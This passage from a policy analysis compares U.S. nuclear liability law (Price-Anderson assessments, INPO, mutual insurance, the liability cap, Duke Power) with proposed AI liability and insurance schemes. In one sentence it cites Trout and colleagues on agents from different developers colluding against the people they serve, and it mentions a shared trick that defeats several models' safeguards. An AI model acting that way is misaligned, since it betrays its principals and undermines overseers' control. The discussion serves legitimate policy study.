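To prepare for another accident like the one in 1979, ANI has hired a contractor that can supply large numbers of adjusters, and it takes part in emergency drills every year. Evacuees would not need a lawyer and would show a driver's license, utility bill or pay stub to prove that they lived or worked in the zone, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *ANI ER FAQ* (2019). Businesses in the zone could also receive interim payments. But ANI would not reimburse volunteers such as Red Cross workers, because the licensee has no legal liability to them, as American Nuclear Insurers (2017) explains.

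The system is fast because officials define the zone and adjusters only have to check an address. Claims from a blackout caused by an AI agent would be almost as easy to handle. The utility would know which homes had lost power and for how long, so an insurer could pay each household a fixed amount. At $300 each, 400,000 households would receive $120 million. That is nearly a quarter of a $500 million policy, so the law might need to limit emergency payments to leave enough for people with serious injuries.

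Addresses would also identify victims if an AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant forced an evacuation, or if officials quarantined a town after a pathogen release. In the hospital example, appointment records would identify patients whose operations the hospital canceled, and pay stubs would identify workers it sent home. They could receive a modest payment for travel or lost wages without waiting for a lawsuit.

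The insurer would still need to know that one of its customers was responsible, which could take much longer than it did in Harrisburg. An insurer owned jointly by the major developers could pay first and charge the responsible member later. Congress would have to decide who pays if no member turned out to be responsible.

Victims with larger claims would still have to prove causation, and simple records would not be enough. Living near Three Mile Island was enough to get a motel bill paid, but not to win a cancer case. After a pathogen attack, a laboratory test might confirm that someone had caught the released strain, but it could not show whether an AI model had helped make that strain.

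Many everyday AI harms leave no simple evidence tying the loss to a particular AI system. A saved conversation can prove that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, but not that the user followed it. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money, the bank's records show the loss but not which model produced the voice. If an AI agent leaks a database, a victim of later identity theft can prove that the leak included their details, but the thieves may have bought the same details elsewhere. Adjusters could not resolve these claims over a weekend, even if the insurer opened more offices.

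## Charging every licensee after an accident

Once a reactor accident uses up the site's own $500 million policy, every company with a large reactor must contribute, including companies whose plants have run safely for decades. This secondary layer may be the hardest one to copy for AI, because it spreads the cost over 95 reactors and there are only a few frontier developers.

### What each reactor would owe

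Licensees share the loss above the primary layer equally, reactor by reactor, until each reactor reaches its maximum assessment of $158.026 million. If L is the total loss to the public, P the primary layer and N the number of reactors, then

assessment per reactor = the smaller of $158.026 million and (L − P) / N

For a $5 billion loss, the equal share is

($5,000 million − $500 million) / 95 ≈ $47.4 million

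This is below the maximum, so each reactor would owe $47.4 million, and a company with four reactors would owe about $189 million. The maximum applies once the loss reaches about $15.5 billion. At that point the reactors together owe

95 × $158.026 million ≈ $15.0 billion

The 5% surcharge could add $0.75 billion, which would raise each reactor's bill to $165.9 million.

A reactor's share does not depend on its size, age or safety record. The one large exception is for small reactors that share a site, which can count as a single reactor. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, which would owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

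### Seven years of payments

The eCFR limits annual payments to $24,714,000 per reactor. At that rate, licensees would take two years to pay for a $5 billion accident. A full assessment would take seven years, with six payments at the limit and a last one of about $9.7 million. The full surcharge could be added to that last payment without exceeding the limit.

The annual limit protects the companies from a sudden bill but delays payment to victims. The companies would pay about $2.3 billion a year for all 95 reactors. After a $15.5 billion accident, the primary layer and the first year's assessments would provide about $2.8 billion, less than a fifth of the loss. Unless somebody lent the rest, many victims would wait years for their money.

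The limit applies to each accident separately, so two accidents in the same year could double a licensee's payments. In that case the U.S. Code lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduce the yearly amount, which would slow compensation further.

When a licensee uses its cash flow to show that it could pay, the NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* counts only the cash left after operating expenses, taxes, interest and dividends.

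The insurance pool would bill the licensees. Under the eCFR's *Indemnity agreements and liens*, a licensee that refused to pay would have to submit financial statements immediately. The NRC could then pay on the licensee's behalf and use the lien and license suspension described earlier to recover the money. This rule allows the NRC to pay, while a neighboring rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*, reads more like a promise to pay.

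If a licensee went bankrupt, the federal government would bear the loss unless it later recovered the money. Other licensees would not have to make up the difference, because the U.S. Code limits each one to its own proportional share.

### The licensee at fault pays the same share

After the $5 billion accident, the licensee of the reactor that caused it would owe $47.4 million for that reactor, the same amount charged for a reactor 2,000 miles away. That is about 1% of the loss above the primary layer, and charges for the other 94 reactors would cover the remaining 99%.

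This gives a licensee very little reason to make its own plant safer. Suppose each reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough for a full assessment. Across 95 reactors, the chance of such an accident would be about 0.95% a year, so each reactor's expected assessment would be

0.95% × $158 million ≈ $1.5 million a year

A licensee that halved the accident risk at its own reactor would cut its expected assessment by about $7,900 a year. If the licensees of the other 94 reactors did the same, it would fall by about $743,000 a year. The assessment therefore gives a licensee a much larger financial stake in safety at the other plants combined than at its own.

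Reactor owners have a stronger reason to protect their own plants, since an accident can cost them far more than their property insurance pays, as it did at Three Mile Island. An AI developer might not have this incentive, because a model that shut down 400 hospitals could leave the developer's data centers undamaged.

A licensee may care about other plants and still not pay to inspect them. If it spent $1 million on inspections that cut the industry's expected assessments by $10 million, it would save only about $105,000 for each of its own reactors. Each licensee would therefore rather let others pay. A joint body can solve this problem by making all licensees share the cost.

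### How reactor owners police one another

American reactor owners created such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants, write report cards and recommend improvements. It also does research and collects good practices. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts one case in which it went further. INPO leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

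Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plant owners set up after the accident, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, so a poor inspection can raise an owner's premiums but doesn't affect its share of a future assessment.

Trout considers American nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation. A Substack essay by Reddy credits the assessments with part of this success, because owners realized that they might have to pay for one another's negligence. The timing suggests otherwise, since Congress introduced the assessments in 1975 but the industry founded INPO and NEIL only after the 1979 accident, which did not trigger any assessments.

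However, the maximum assessment was only $5 million per reactor until 1988, by which time INPO already existed. The history is therefore good evidence that a small assessment does not make companies watch one another, but little evidence about whether a large one would.

Fear for the industry's reputation probably mattered more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells $1.08 million of electricity a day, about five months offline would cost it as much in lost revenue as a full assessment. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. An owner that fears such a shutdown has a strong reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, even if it never expects to pay an assessment.

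A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose poor practices at both companies. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle before more came out. The assessments played no part in this, because the dispute was over the damaged plant and not the neighbors' losses.

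INPO has relied on the threat of regulation from the beginning. INPO's leak worked because the NRC could punish the company, and some scholars Trout cites argue that the industry would stop policing itself without the threat of stricter regulation. Trout also notes that Three Mile Island happened even though American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) covered the plant, and sees this as a sign that mutuals prevent accidents better than investor-owned insurers. This is weak evidence, because it compares ANI before the accident with NEIL after it, and much else about nuclear safety changed in between.

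### Six companies instead of 95 reactors

The six companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) make a convenient hypothetical pool. To raise the same $15 billion as the nuclear industry, each would owe

$15 billion / 6 = $2.5 billion

This is about 16 times the maximum for a reactor. If one company could not pay and the others had to cover its share, each of the remaining five would owe $3 billion. If the law followed the nuclear rule and charged no company more than its own share, the pool would shrink to $12.5 billion unless the government made up the difference. One bankrupt company would remove 17% of the money, compared with about 1% for a missing reactor in the nuclear pool.

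The number of members is also uncertain. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and a law that put liability on developers might leave it out. The other five would then owe $3 billion each from the start, and $3.75 billion if one of them failed.

Congress would also need a different annual limit. At the nuclear limit of $24.7 million a year, each company would take about a century to pay $2.5 billion. If the annual limit were the same share of the total as it is under the nuclear law, each would pay about $391 million a year and finish in the seventh year.

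A small pool has an important advantage. Each member bears a larger share of every loss, so it has more reason to prevent them. The developer at fault would pay a sixth of the loss above its insurance. Inspections that cost $1 million and prevented $10 million of expected assessments would save each member about $1.7 million, so even a single member would gain by paying for them all. Assessments might therefore give AI developers more reason to monitor one another than they gave reactor owners, but monitoring would work only if the developers allowed inspections.

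### Dividing the bill among unequal companies

Equal shares are reasonably fair for large reactors, which resemble one another much more than AI companies do. Google could pay $2.5 billion from its advertising profits, but a developer that loses money every year would have to borrow it. A newcomer would owe as much as the market leader, which might discourage companies from entering the market.

Congress could instead divide the cost by AI revenue. A company with half of the members' combined AI revenue would owe $7.5 billion, and one with 2% would owe $300 million. The small company would owe only that much even for a disaster it had caused itself, and would have little reason to watch the others. Revenue also doesn't measure the danger from a model that its developer is still testing.

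Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) proposes charging companies according to how risky they are. A formula could estimate this risk from a company's AI revenue and computing power use, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses financial and risk measures to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. Computing power would at least capture unreleased models. But neither measure can distinguish a careful developer from a careless one of the same size, so the formula would reward companies for being smaller rather than safer.

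A minimum charge would reduce the problem with small members. If each of the six owed $500 million and they split the remaining $12 billion in proportion to AI revenue, the company with 2% of the revenue would owe $740 million and the company with half of it $6.5 billion. The small company would have more to lose from an accident, but the charge would make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

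### Accidents that involve several developers

A pool works best when its members are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. AI developers use similar training methods and often the same software, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. Suppose criminals used such a trick on the models of three members and caused $15.5 billion of damage with each. If the law counted this as three accidents, each of the six members would owe $7.5 billion. If it counted the attacks as one accident, each would owe $2.5 billion, but the victims of all three attacks would have to share a single pool. Congress would have to choose between these rules in advance, since the companies and the victims would disagree afterward.

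Agents from different developers might also cause an accident that none of them would have caused alone. Trout and colleagues list three ways this could happen: the agents fail to coordinate, work against each other, or work together against the people they are supposed to serve. In the hospital example, a scheduling agent and a security agent might each react to the other's changes until the network failed, even if both models had passed every test their developers gave them.

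Equal assessments would let the pool pay the hospital's patients before anyone worked out which developer was at fault, because each member owes the same amount whoever is to blame. The patients would still have to show that members' models had caused the harm.

### Finding the money after a market crash

A utility can usually keep selling electricity from its other plants after a reactor accident, but an AI developer might find it much harder to raise money after an AI disaster. Investors would probably sell shares in all the developers at once, because they would expect new regulation and wonder whether other developers' models had the same flaw.

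The damage could spread beyond AI companies. According to Trout and colleagues, AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a wider slowdown. They compare this with the September 11, 2001 attacks, after which insurers excluded terrorism from their policies and some airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans.

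The members of an AI pool might therefore have to raise $2.5 billion each when banks were least willing to lend. A certified statement of cash flow, which the NRC accepts from reactor licensees, would be poor security because the disaster could wipe out the cash flow. A letter of credit would be better because a bank would have to pay even if the developer could not. However, a severe crash might also weaken the bank.

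Government securities in escrow are the safest choice because the money already exists. They are also expensive. If a developer could earn 12% by investing in its own business and the securities paid 4%, setting aside $2.5 billion would cost it

(12% − 4%) × $2.5 billion = $200 million a year

Congress could require developers to put only the first year's payment of $391 million in escrow and to back the rest with letters of credit from several banks. The escrow would cost each developer about $31 million a year, and the banks would charge fees for the letters of credit. Victims could be sure of some money right away. This matters more than usual because the regulator's main threat, suspending a developer that fails to pay, would be weak. A suspension would cut off the revenue the developer needed to make its payments.

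### Cooperation and antitrust law

When reactor owners founded INPO, most were regional monopolies that did not compete for one another's customers. AI developers compete directly for customers, engineers and investors. They would be reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect an unreleased model, and antitrust law restricts agreements between them that limit competition.

Developers could probably exchange accident reports or agree on how to test a model for hacking ability without doing much harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend, because customers would wait longer for better products and the companies might have commercial reasons for the delay.

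Yet an agreement about releases might prevent the worst accidents. Trout points to a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the step depends on whoever is most optimistic, who may also be the most mistaken. Suppose each of six developers had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe and releasing it. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

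1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Requiring the others' consent would reduce this risk, but would also let five companies block a competitor's best product. A public agency or independent inspectors could make the decision with less of a conflict of interest.

Trout thinks compulsory insurance through a common insurer could protect the industry from antitrust law on safety matters. Congress should make this exemption explicit, since companies are unlikely to rely on an implied one when a mistake could lead to expensive lawsuits. The exemption could cover incident reports, safety tests and research, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. The developers already have a joint safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

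Competitors sometimes insure one another. Friedman notes that many of the largest US law firms have formed mutual insurers even though they compete fiercely and could buy ordinary policies. This is an encouraging but limited precedent for AI companies. One law firm's mistake does not usually endanger other firms' reputations, and a mutual can inspect how a firm handles deadlines without seeing anything as valuable as an unreleased AI model.

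### Charging the company at fault first

Friedman proposes a rule called shared residual liability, under which the other developers pay only for damage that the company at fault cannot afford to cover. The rule is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, which charge the surviving insurers to protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Friedman would apply it only to catastrophes.

This corrects the main weakness of the nuclear assessments. A developer that could pay $10 billion would have to spend all of it before its competitors owed anything, which would give it much more reason to prevent an accident. Competitors would also have good reason to watch the companies least able to pay for their own mistakes.

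The table compares the rules for a $15.5 billion disaster, assuming $500 million of insurance and six developers. For simplicity, it divides the other developers' share equally instead of by riskiness.

| Rule | Company at fault pays | Each of the other five pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal assessments | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Shared residual liability, if the company at fault can pay $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
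| Shared residual liability, if the company at fault can pay $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Shared residual liability above a fixed $5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

The third row shows that the rule does little to change the behavior of a poor company, which loses everything it has under ordinary liability too. Any improvement would have to come from its competitors, who would owe $2.8 billion each if the poor company caused a disaster. They might share safety research with it or refuse to do business with it unless it accepted inspections.

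Shared residual liability could also be slow. A court might take years to establish how much a bankrupt developer could pay, and its competitors would have an incentive to argue that it still had money. Equal assessments avoid this dispute. Friedman would allow lawmakers to choose a fixed threshold instead, as in the last row of the table. The other developers could then start paying as soon as the loss passed $5.5 billion, including the insurance. If the company at fault could not pay its $5 billion, they could advance the shortfall and try to recover it later.

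The proposal would also need an upper limit on liability. Friedman mentions an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that an AI-assisted virus might do more damage. Five competitors could not pay that much, and making them liable for all of it would bankrupt the industry long before it compensated everyone. Once liability was large enough to bankrupt them all, raising it further would not give them any more reason to watch one another.

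### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (Lawfare, 2026), proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. Members of a mutual pay premiums before an accident and get back any money it does not need. The AI mutual would also enforce safety standards, let members review one another's incidents and fund shared research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in how insurers govern AI.

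Unlike an assessment, a mutual could charge a careless developer more before anything went wrong, as NEIL does with badly run plants. It could also investigate an incident without waiting for a lawsuit. Dattani and two coauthors complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without any expert investigation into what went wrong. The settlement between Three Mile Island's owner and the reactor's manufacturer is a good example. But developers that own the insurer might want to keep its findings private, so the law should require the insurer to send those findings to a regulator.

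Mutual insurance is much older than nuclear power. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Fires in Philadelphia were common enough for such an insurer to learn from its claims, and most houses would not burn in the same year. An AI mutual would have about six members and might go decades without a catastrophe to learn from.

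A mutual would also take a long time to save enough money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring each major developer to carry about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, and Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If a mutual charged six developers 10% each for $2 billion of cover, it would collect $1.2 billion a year. Without claims, expenses or investment income, it would need 12.5 years to accumulate $15 billion.

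Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to work with traditional insurers but to get most of its money elsewhere. It would therefore probably also need the right to charge members after an accident. The problem of collecting billions from developers during a crash would then return, though the sum needed would shrink each year as the mutual's savings grew.

Owning the insurer would give developers some control over one another, because members could vote on its board. Trout considers this about as close as rivals could come to voting on one another's conduct. But if insurance were compulsory, five of six members could put the sixth out of business by refusing to cover it. A developer would need the right to appeal a refusal to a public agency, and the board would need independent members who could outvote the largest companies.

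The members might also agree to be equally careless. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so a mutual that covered every major developer could save money by keeping the normal standard low. Trout warns that such a mutual might oppose a safety improvement by one member because it would make the others look negligent. Strict liability would remove that incentive, since the mutual would have to pay for a catastrophe even if few developers took the precaution that was missing.

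## The liability cap and the government's part above it

Once every licensee has paid its full assessment, the industry has reached its liability cap and owes nothing more in court, however much damage remains. Congress has pledged only to consider compensating people near the plants for the rest. The owners of large reactors lost their federal indemnity in 1982, though writing about AI often includes one as a third layer that pays when the industry's money runs out.

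### How the federal indemnity ended

In 1957 the government agreed by contract to pay up to $500 million of a licensee's liability above its $60 million of private insurance. As insurers offered more, the government's share fell by the same amount. A White House memo from Gerald Ford's presidency, held by the Ford Library, lists $435 million of government indemnity and $125 million of insurance, still totaling $560 million.

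U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) set out to end the arrangement. Its stated purposes include "the phaseout of governmental indemnity". The law introduced assessments of $2 million to $5 million per reactor and limited the indemnity to licensees whose required protection came to less than $560 million. Because the assessments counted toward that sum, the government's share for a large reactor became

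federal indemnity = $560 million − (private insurance + assessments on all reactors)

Each new reactor therefore reduced the government's indemnity by up to $5 million. The indemnity reached zero when 80 reactors owed $5 million each and private insurance stood at $160 million.

| Date | Private insurance | Assessments | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
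| 1975, before the new law | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| March 1979 | $140 million | $335 million | $85 million | $560 million |
| Late 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| February 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion, with the surcharge | None | $16.3 billion |

After 1982 the cap could rise with the number of reactors. A lawyer defending the Act told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1978 that the cap might reach $1 billion by 1985. With an assessment of $5 million per reactor, reaching $1 billion would have taken about 170 reactors, and the country has never had many more than 110. The cap did not rise substantially until Congress raised the assessments in 1988.

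Some official summaries are still unclear about whether the government indemnifies large reactors. The Congressional Research Service writes that the NRC protects reactor licensees against damage awards above their liability limit, though it also explains that Congress would have to approve any such payment. Under the statute, as published on govinfo, the NRC cannot indemnify the licensee of a large reactor, and the licensee does not need indemnity because it cannot owe more than the cap. The 2021 report by Arceneaux and colleagues discusses whether to reinstate the government's indemnity for large reactors, which suggests that they no longer have it.

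The mistake matters for AI because an indemnity gives victims a solvent party to collect from, while a cap stops them from collecting more than a set amount, even if the company that hurt them still has money.

### Who still has an indemnity

The largest remaining indemnity covers contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. Congress set it at $10 billion per accident in 2005, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $16.6 billion by 2023. The department may require a contractor to buy some insurance first, but taxpayers could have to pay the whole amount. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity was cost-effective and had no adequate alternative.

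Government contractors are a special case because they take the risk on the government's behalf. That reasoning could apply to a developer training a model for the Energy Department, but not to one selling chatbots to the public.

The contractors' indemnity also seems to cover willful or reckless misconduct, since testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 pointed out that the law set no evident limit in such cases. The department can fine contractors that break safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations. Courts cannot award punitive damages against a company if the government has to pay its liability for the accident, because taxpayers would end up paying them.

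Reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity still have a federal layer. In a Congressional Research Service example, a plant built from six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay the next $486 million. The total of $560 million is about 1/29 of the cap for a large reactor, though the plant could produce nearly half as much power.

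Universities and other nonprofit educational institutions with reactors do not have to buy insurance. The government covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million.

The law sets the basic fee for an indemnity at $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of heat a commercial reactor can produce. At that rate, a large reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would have paid

3,000 × $30 = $90,000 a year

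In return for the fee, a reactor's operator got up to $500 million of government cover. At that rate, the government would have broken even if it paid the full amount about once every 5,600 years at each reactor. The government could lower the fee as private insurance grew, but Congress set the basic rate without estimating how often accidents would happen. Trout's survey of experts is meant to improve on this crude pricing.

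### What Congress has promised

If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act sets a procedure in motion:

- The NRC surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress, the courts and the public.
- An insurer or any other interested person can ask the federal court to find that liability may exceed the cap. After that finding, total payments cannot pass 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval.
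- The court approves a plan for sharing out the money, with some of it set aside for illnesses that have not yet appeared.
- Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President sends Congress an estimate of the uncovered losses, possible sources of money, and at least one plan for "full and prompt compensation for all valid claims".
- The Senate has 60 days in session to approve a plan. Senators cannot amend the resolution, and they can debate it for at most ten hours.

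The rules make it hard for a Senate committee to stall the plan, because any senator who supports it can try to force a vote after 20 days. But senators can still vote no, and a plan that has not passed within the 60 days counts as rejected. The House must also agree, and the Act gives it no deadline. Even if both chambers approve the plan, victims get nothing until Congress provides the money, and no court could order Congress to do so.

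Congress strengthened the wording in 1988. In the 1975 version, it had promised to take whatever action it thought necessary "to protect the public from the consequences" of a disaster. The current version makes full and prompt compensation the aim, but Congress still decides what is necessary to achieve it.

The cap limits what courts can make reactor licensees pay, but Section 2210(e) allows Congress to tax them later to cover the remaining losses. Such a tax could fall on careful and careless companies alike, so the prospect of it probably does little to make any one plant safer.

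Congress would also have a role before losses reached the cap. Licensees may take seven years to pay their assessments, so the Act directs the NRC to ask Congress for an advance, or to borrow from the Treasury if Congress has authorized it. The licensees must repay the money with interest. This could spare victims most of the wait at little cost to taxpayers, if Congress acts quickly.

The pledge would be easy to copy into an AI law because it commits nobody to spend anything, but the procedure around it is more useful. If an AI agent shut down 400 hospitals and claims exceeded the available money, the court's 15% rule would stop the first hospitals to sue from taking it all before patients' families filed. The 90-day deadline would at least make the President propose something while the disaster was still in the news.

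### The challenge to the cap in *Duke Power*

In 1973, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued Duke Power and federal nuclear regulators. One of the plants, McGuire, was about 17 miles from Charlotte. The plaintiffs argued that the cap on liability, then $560 million, was unconstitutional.

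The trial judge agreed with them. McMillan (1977), in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, gave several reasons why the cap denied victims due process:

- **The amount had no rational connection to the danger.** Death or serious injury to 500 or 1,000 people could produce losses far above $560 million, even without any property damage.
- **A low cap encouraged carelessness.** McMillan acknowledged that a meltdown would devastate the company's own finances, but thought the cap still weakened its reasons to protect the public.
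- **Victims received too little in exchange.** The Act made companies give up the defense that they had been careful, but North Carolina courts already applied strict liability to blasting and would probably do the same for reactors.
- **Compensation could be slow.** Once claims passed 15% of the cap, victims could recover only a share of a limited fund, and a judge might have to hold some of it back for decades.

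McMillan also found that the Act denied equal protection. Congress had encouraged nuclear power for the benefit of the whole country, but the cap put the cost of a catastrophe on the people who lived downwind. A treaty limited airline passengers' claims too, but those passengers had chosen to fly. The Act's cap applied even when an accident resulted from gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

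When the government pointed to the pledge, McMillan replied that "Mr. Micawber would like that idea", referring to the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up. He reasoned that a future Congress might be generous, but due process required a "reasonable, certain and adequate provision" for compensation now.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold if Congress had a rational reason for it. The Court held that encouraging private companies to build reactors was such a reason. *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a law journal comment on the case, notes that Burger accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary because nobody could know how much an accident would cost.

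The Court also rejected McMillan's argument about carelessness. It relied on the NRC's safety review and reasoned that the utility would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. That was plausible for Duke, whose McGuire plant cost about $1 billion, but an AI developer might lose no property.

The pledge was important to the Supreme Court's decision. The Court did not settle whether Congress must give victims something in return for limiting their claims, because it thought the Act already did. It called the assured $560 million, together with the commitment to take further action, a "fair and reasonable substitute" for suing a company that might soon run out of money. The Court compared the Act with what victims could realistically collect from a bankrupt utility, rather than with full compensation, as McMillan had.

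*Judges as Statesmen* agrees that Congress meant to commit itself to some kind of compensation, but notes that the law did not specify how much it would provide or how firm the commitment was. Without further help, victims of a disaster costing many billions of dollars might have received a tenth of their losses or less.

A cap on AI liability would probably survive a similar challenge, since courts rarely strike down economic regulation, but Congress would need to justify it differently. The evidence in *Duke Power* was that suppliers would refuse to take part without the Act. One Duke witness was willing to recommend building the plants anyway, but said several suppliers had insisted on the Act's protection. AI companies and their suppliers have not made a cap a condition of taking part. A cap without a guaranteed fund for victims would be even harder to defend, because the Court relied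 on the fund when it called the Act a fair substitute for tort remedies.

### What the cap is worth to a reactor owner

Economists usually measure the subsidy as the amount the cap saves an operator per reactor each year, compared with insuring against the full risk, and their estimates vary widely.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap subsidized each reactor by about $22 million a year under the 1988 rules. They inferred from insurers' premiums how likely insurers thought various losses were, then extrapolated to losses that nobody would insure. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor, and described the estimate as rough. These figures use the prices of different years,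 but inflation explains little of the gap.

Most of the difficulty comes from accidents so rare that almost no data exist. Take an accident that costs the public $100 billion. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the industry avoids paying $83.7 billion. The annual value of that protection for one reactor depends on the chance of the accident:

| Chance per reactor each year | Value of the cap |
|---|---|
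| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $837,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $84,000 |

Premiums reflect insurers' views of only the first $500 million of damage, so they can't show which row is right. Two insurers who agreed about that layer could still disagree a hundredfold about the likelihood of a $100 billion accident. The table's estimates also depend on the cap, which was about $560 million in 1982 and is now 29 times as high.

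Another problem is that the price of full insurance exaggerates what the law saves the owner compared with ordinary liability, because bankruptcy already limits what the owner would have to pay. If Congress repealed the cap, a utility with $20 billion of assets could still pay at most that much toward a $100 billion accident, and bankruptcy would protect it from the other $80 billion. Whipple and Okrent (1978) looked for technologies whose worst accidents would cost far more than the responsible company's insurance and assets, and treated this shortfall as a practical limit on what victims could recover. The price of full insurance is still a good measure of the risk that the public bears.

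The smallest estimate of the saving from the cap, $600,000 a year, is about half of what a single-reactor site pays for its primary insurance, yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the industry still regards the cap as a prerequisite for building reactors. This may be because investors worry about the worst case, which an average obscures. A company can treat $600,000 a year as a minor expense and still refuse to accept a tiny chance of losing everything, especially if no insurer will cover that risk at any price.

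### Whether a cap would make AI developers careless

Trout's case for capping AI liability also rests on the fact that bankruptcy limits how much a company can be made to pay. A fully insured $50 billion cap would make the hypothetical $10 billion company described earlier pay more for its risks, which critics who call every cap a gift to industry overlook.

The argument does not work for the richest developers. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a safety measure costing $300 million a year would remove the danger. The company's expected cost from the disaster, before any insurer's expenses, would be:

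| Liability cap | Expected cost per year | Does the $300 million measure pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | Yes |
| $200 billion | $200 million | No |
| $50 billion | $50 million | No |

Compulsory insurance would not give developers a reason to prevent damage above the cap, because the premium would reflect only the damage below it. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so even the $200 billion figure that Trout mentions would be far below what it could lose. A single cap for every developer would give the most protection to the companies best able to pay.

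Insurers do not need a cap on liability, because each policy already limits what they pay. American drivers usually have to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but a driver who causes more damage than the policy covers still owes the rest. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Congress could adopt both without capping anyone's liability.

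Developers that have to help pay for a disaster they didn't cause have the strongest need for a cap, because none could promise an unlimited amount. Price-Anderson applies the same cap to the licensee at fault and the other licensees, but an AI law could treat them separately. Each of the other developers might owe at most $2.5 billion, for example, while the one at fault remained liable up to the full value of its assets. This would work much like Friedman's shared residual liability, with a fixed limit on what competitors owe.

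Trout's concern about affordability remains, but it supports a high cap better than a low one. A temporary cap would be easier to accept, but Congress hoped in 1957 that reactors would need their cap for only ten years. Three decades later, *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a law journal article, complained that the temporary measure had become permanent.

### Charging developers for near misses

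Weil wants developers to face uncapped liability. Since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents caused by the same kind of failure, when the company can still pay. The damages would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues also recommend expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks.

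The amount follows from the probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of breaking into a hospital and causing $10 million of damage, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster through the same flaw. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to charge it, after each break-in,

$10 million / 1% = $1 billion

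The developer would pay this on top of the $10 million it owed the hospital. Because it would still be solvent, the threat of paying could influence its behavior in a way that a trillion-dollar judgment could not. This is an advantage over a cap with compulsory insurance, which leaves out any part of the disaster that no insurer will cover.

The weakness is the 1-in-100,000 figure. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the right charge would be $10 million, and a jury would have to choose between the two estimates after hearing experts who had never seen such a disaster. The courts in the Three Mile Island cases struggled to estimate radiation doses that people had received. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen would be harder, and insurers would have trouble pricing a policy that depended on the jury's estimate. Some states do not allow companies to insure against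 punitive damages.

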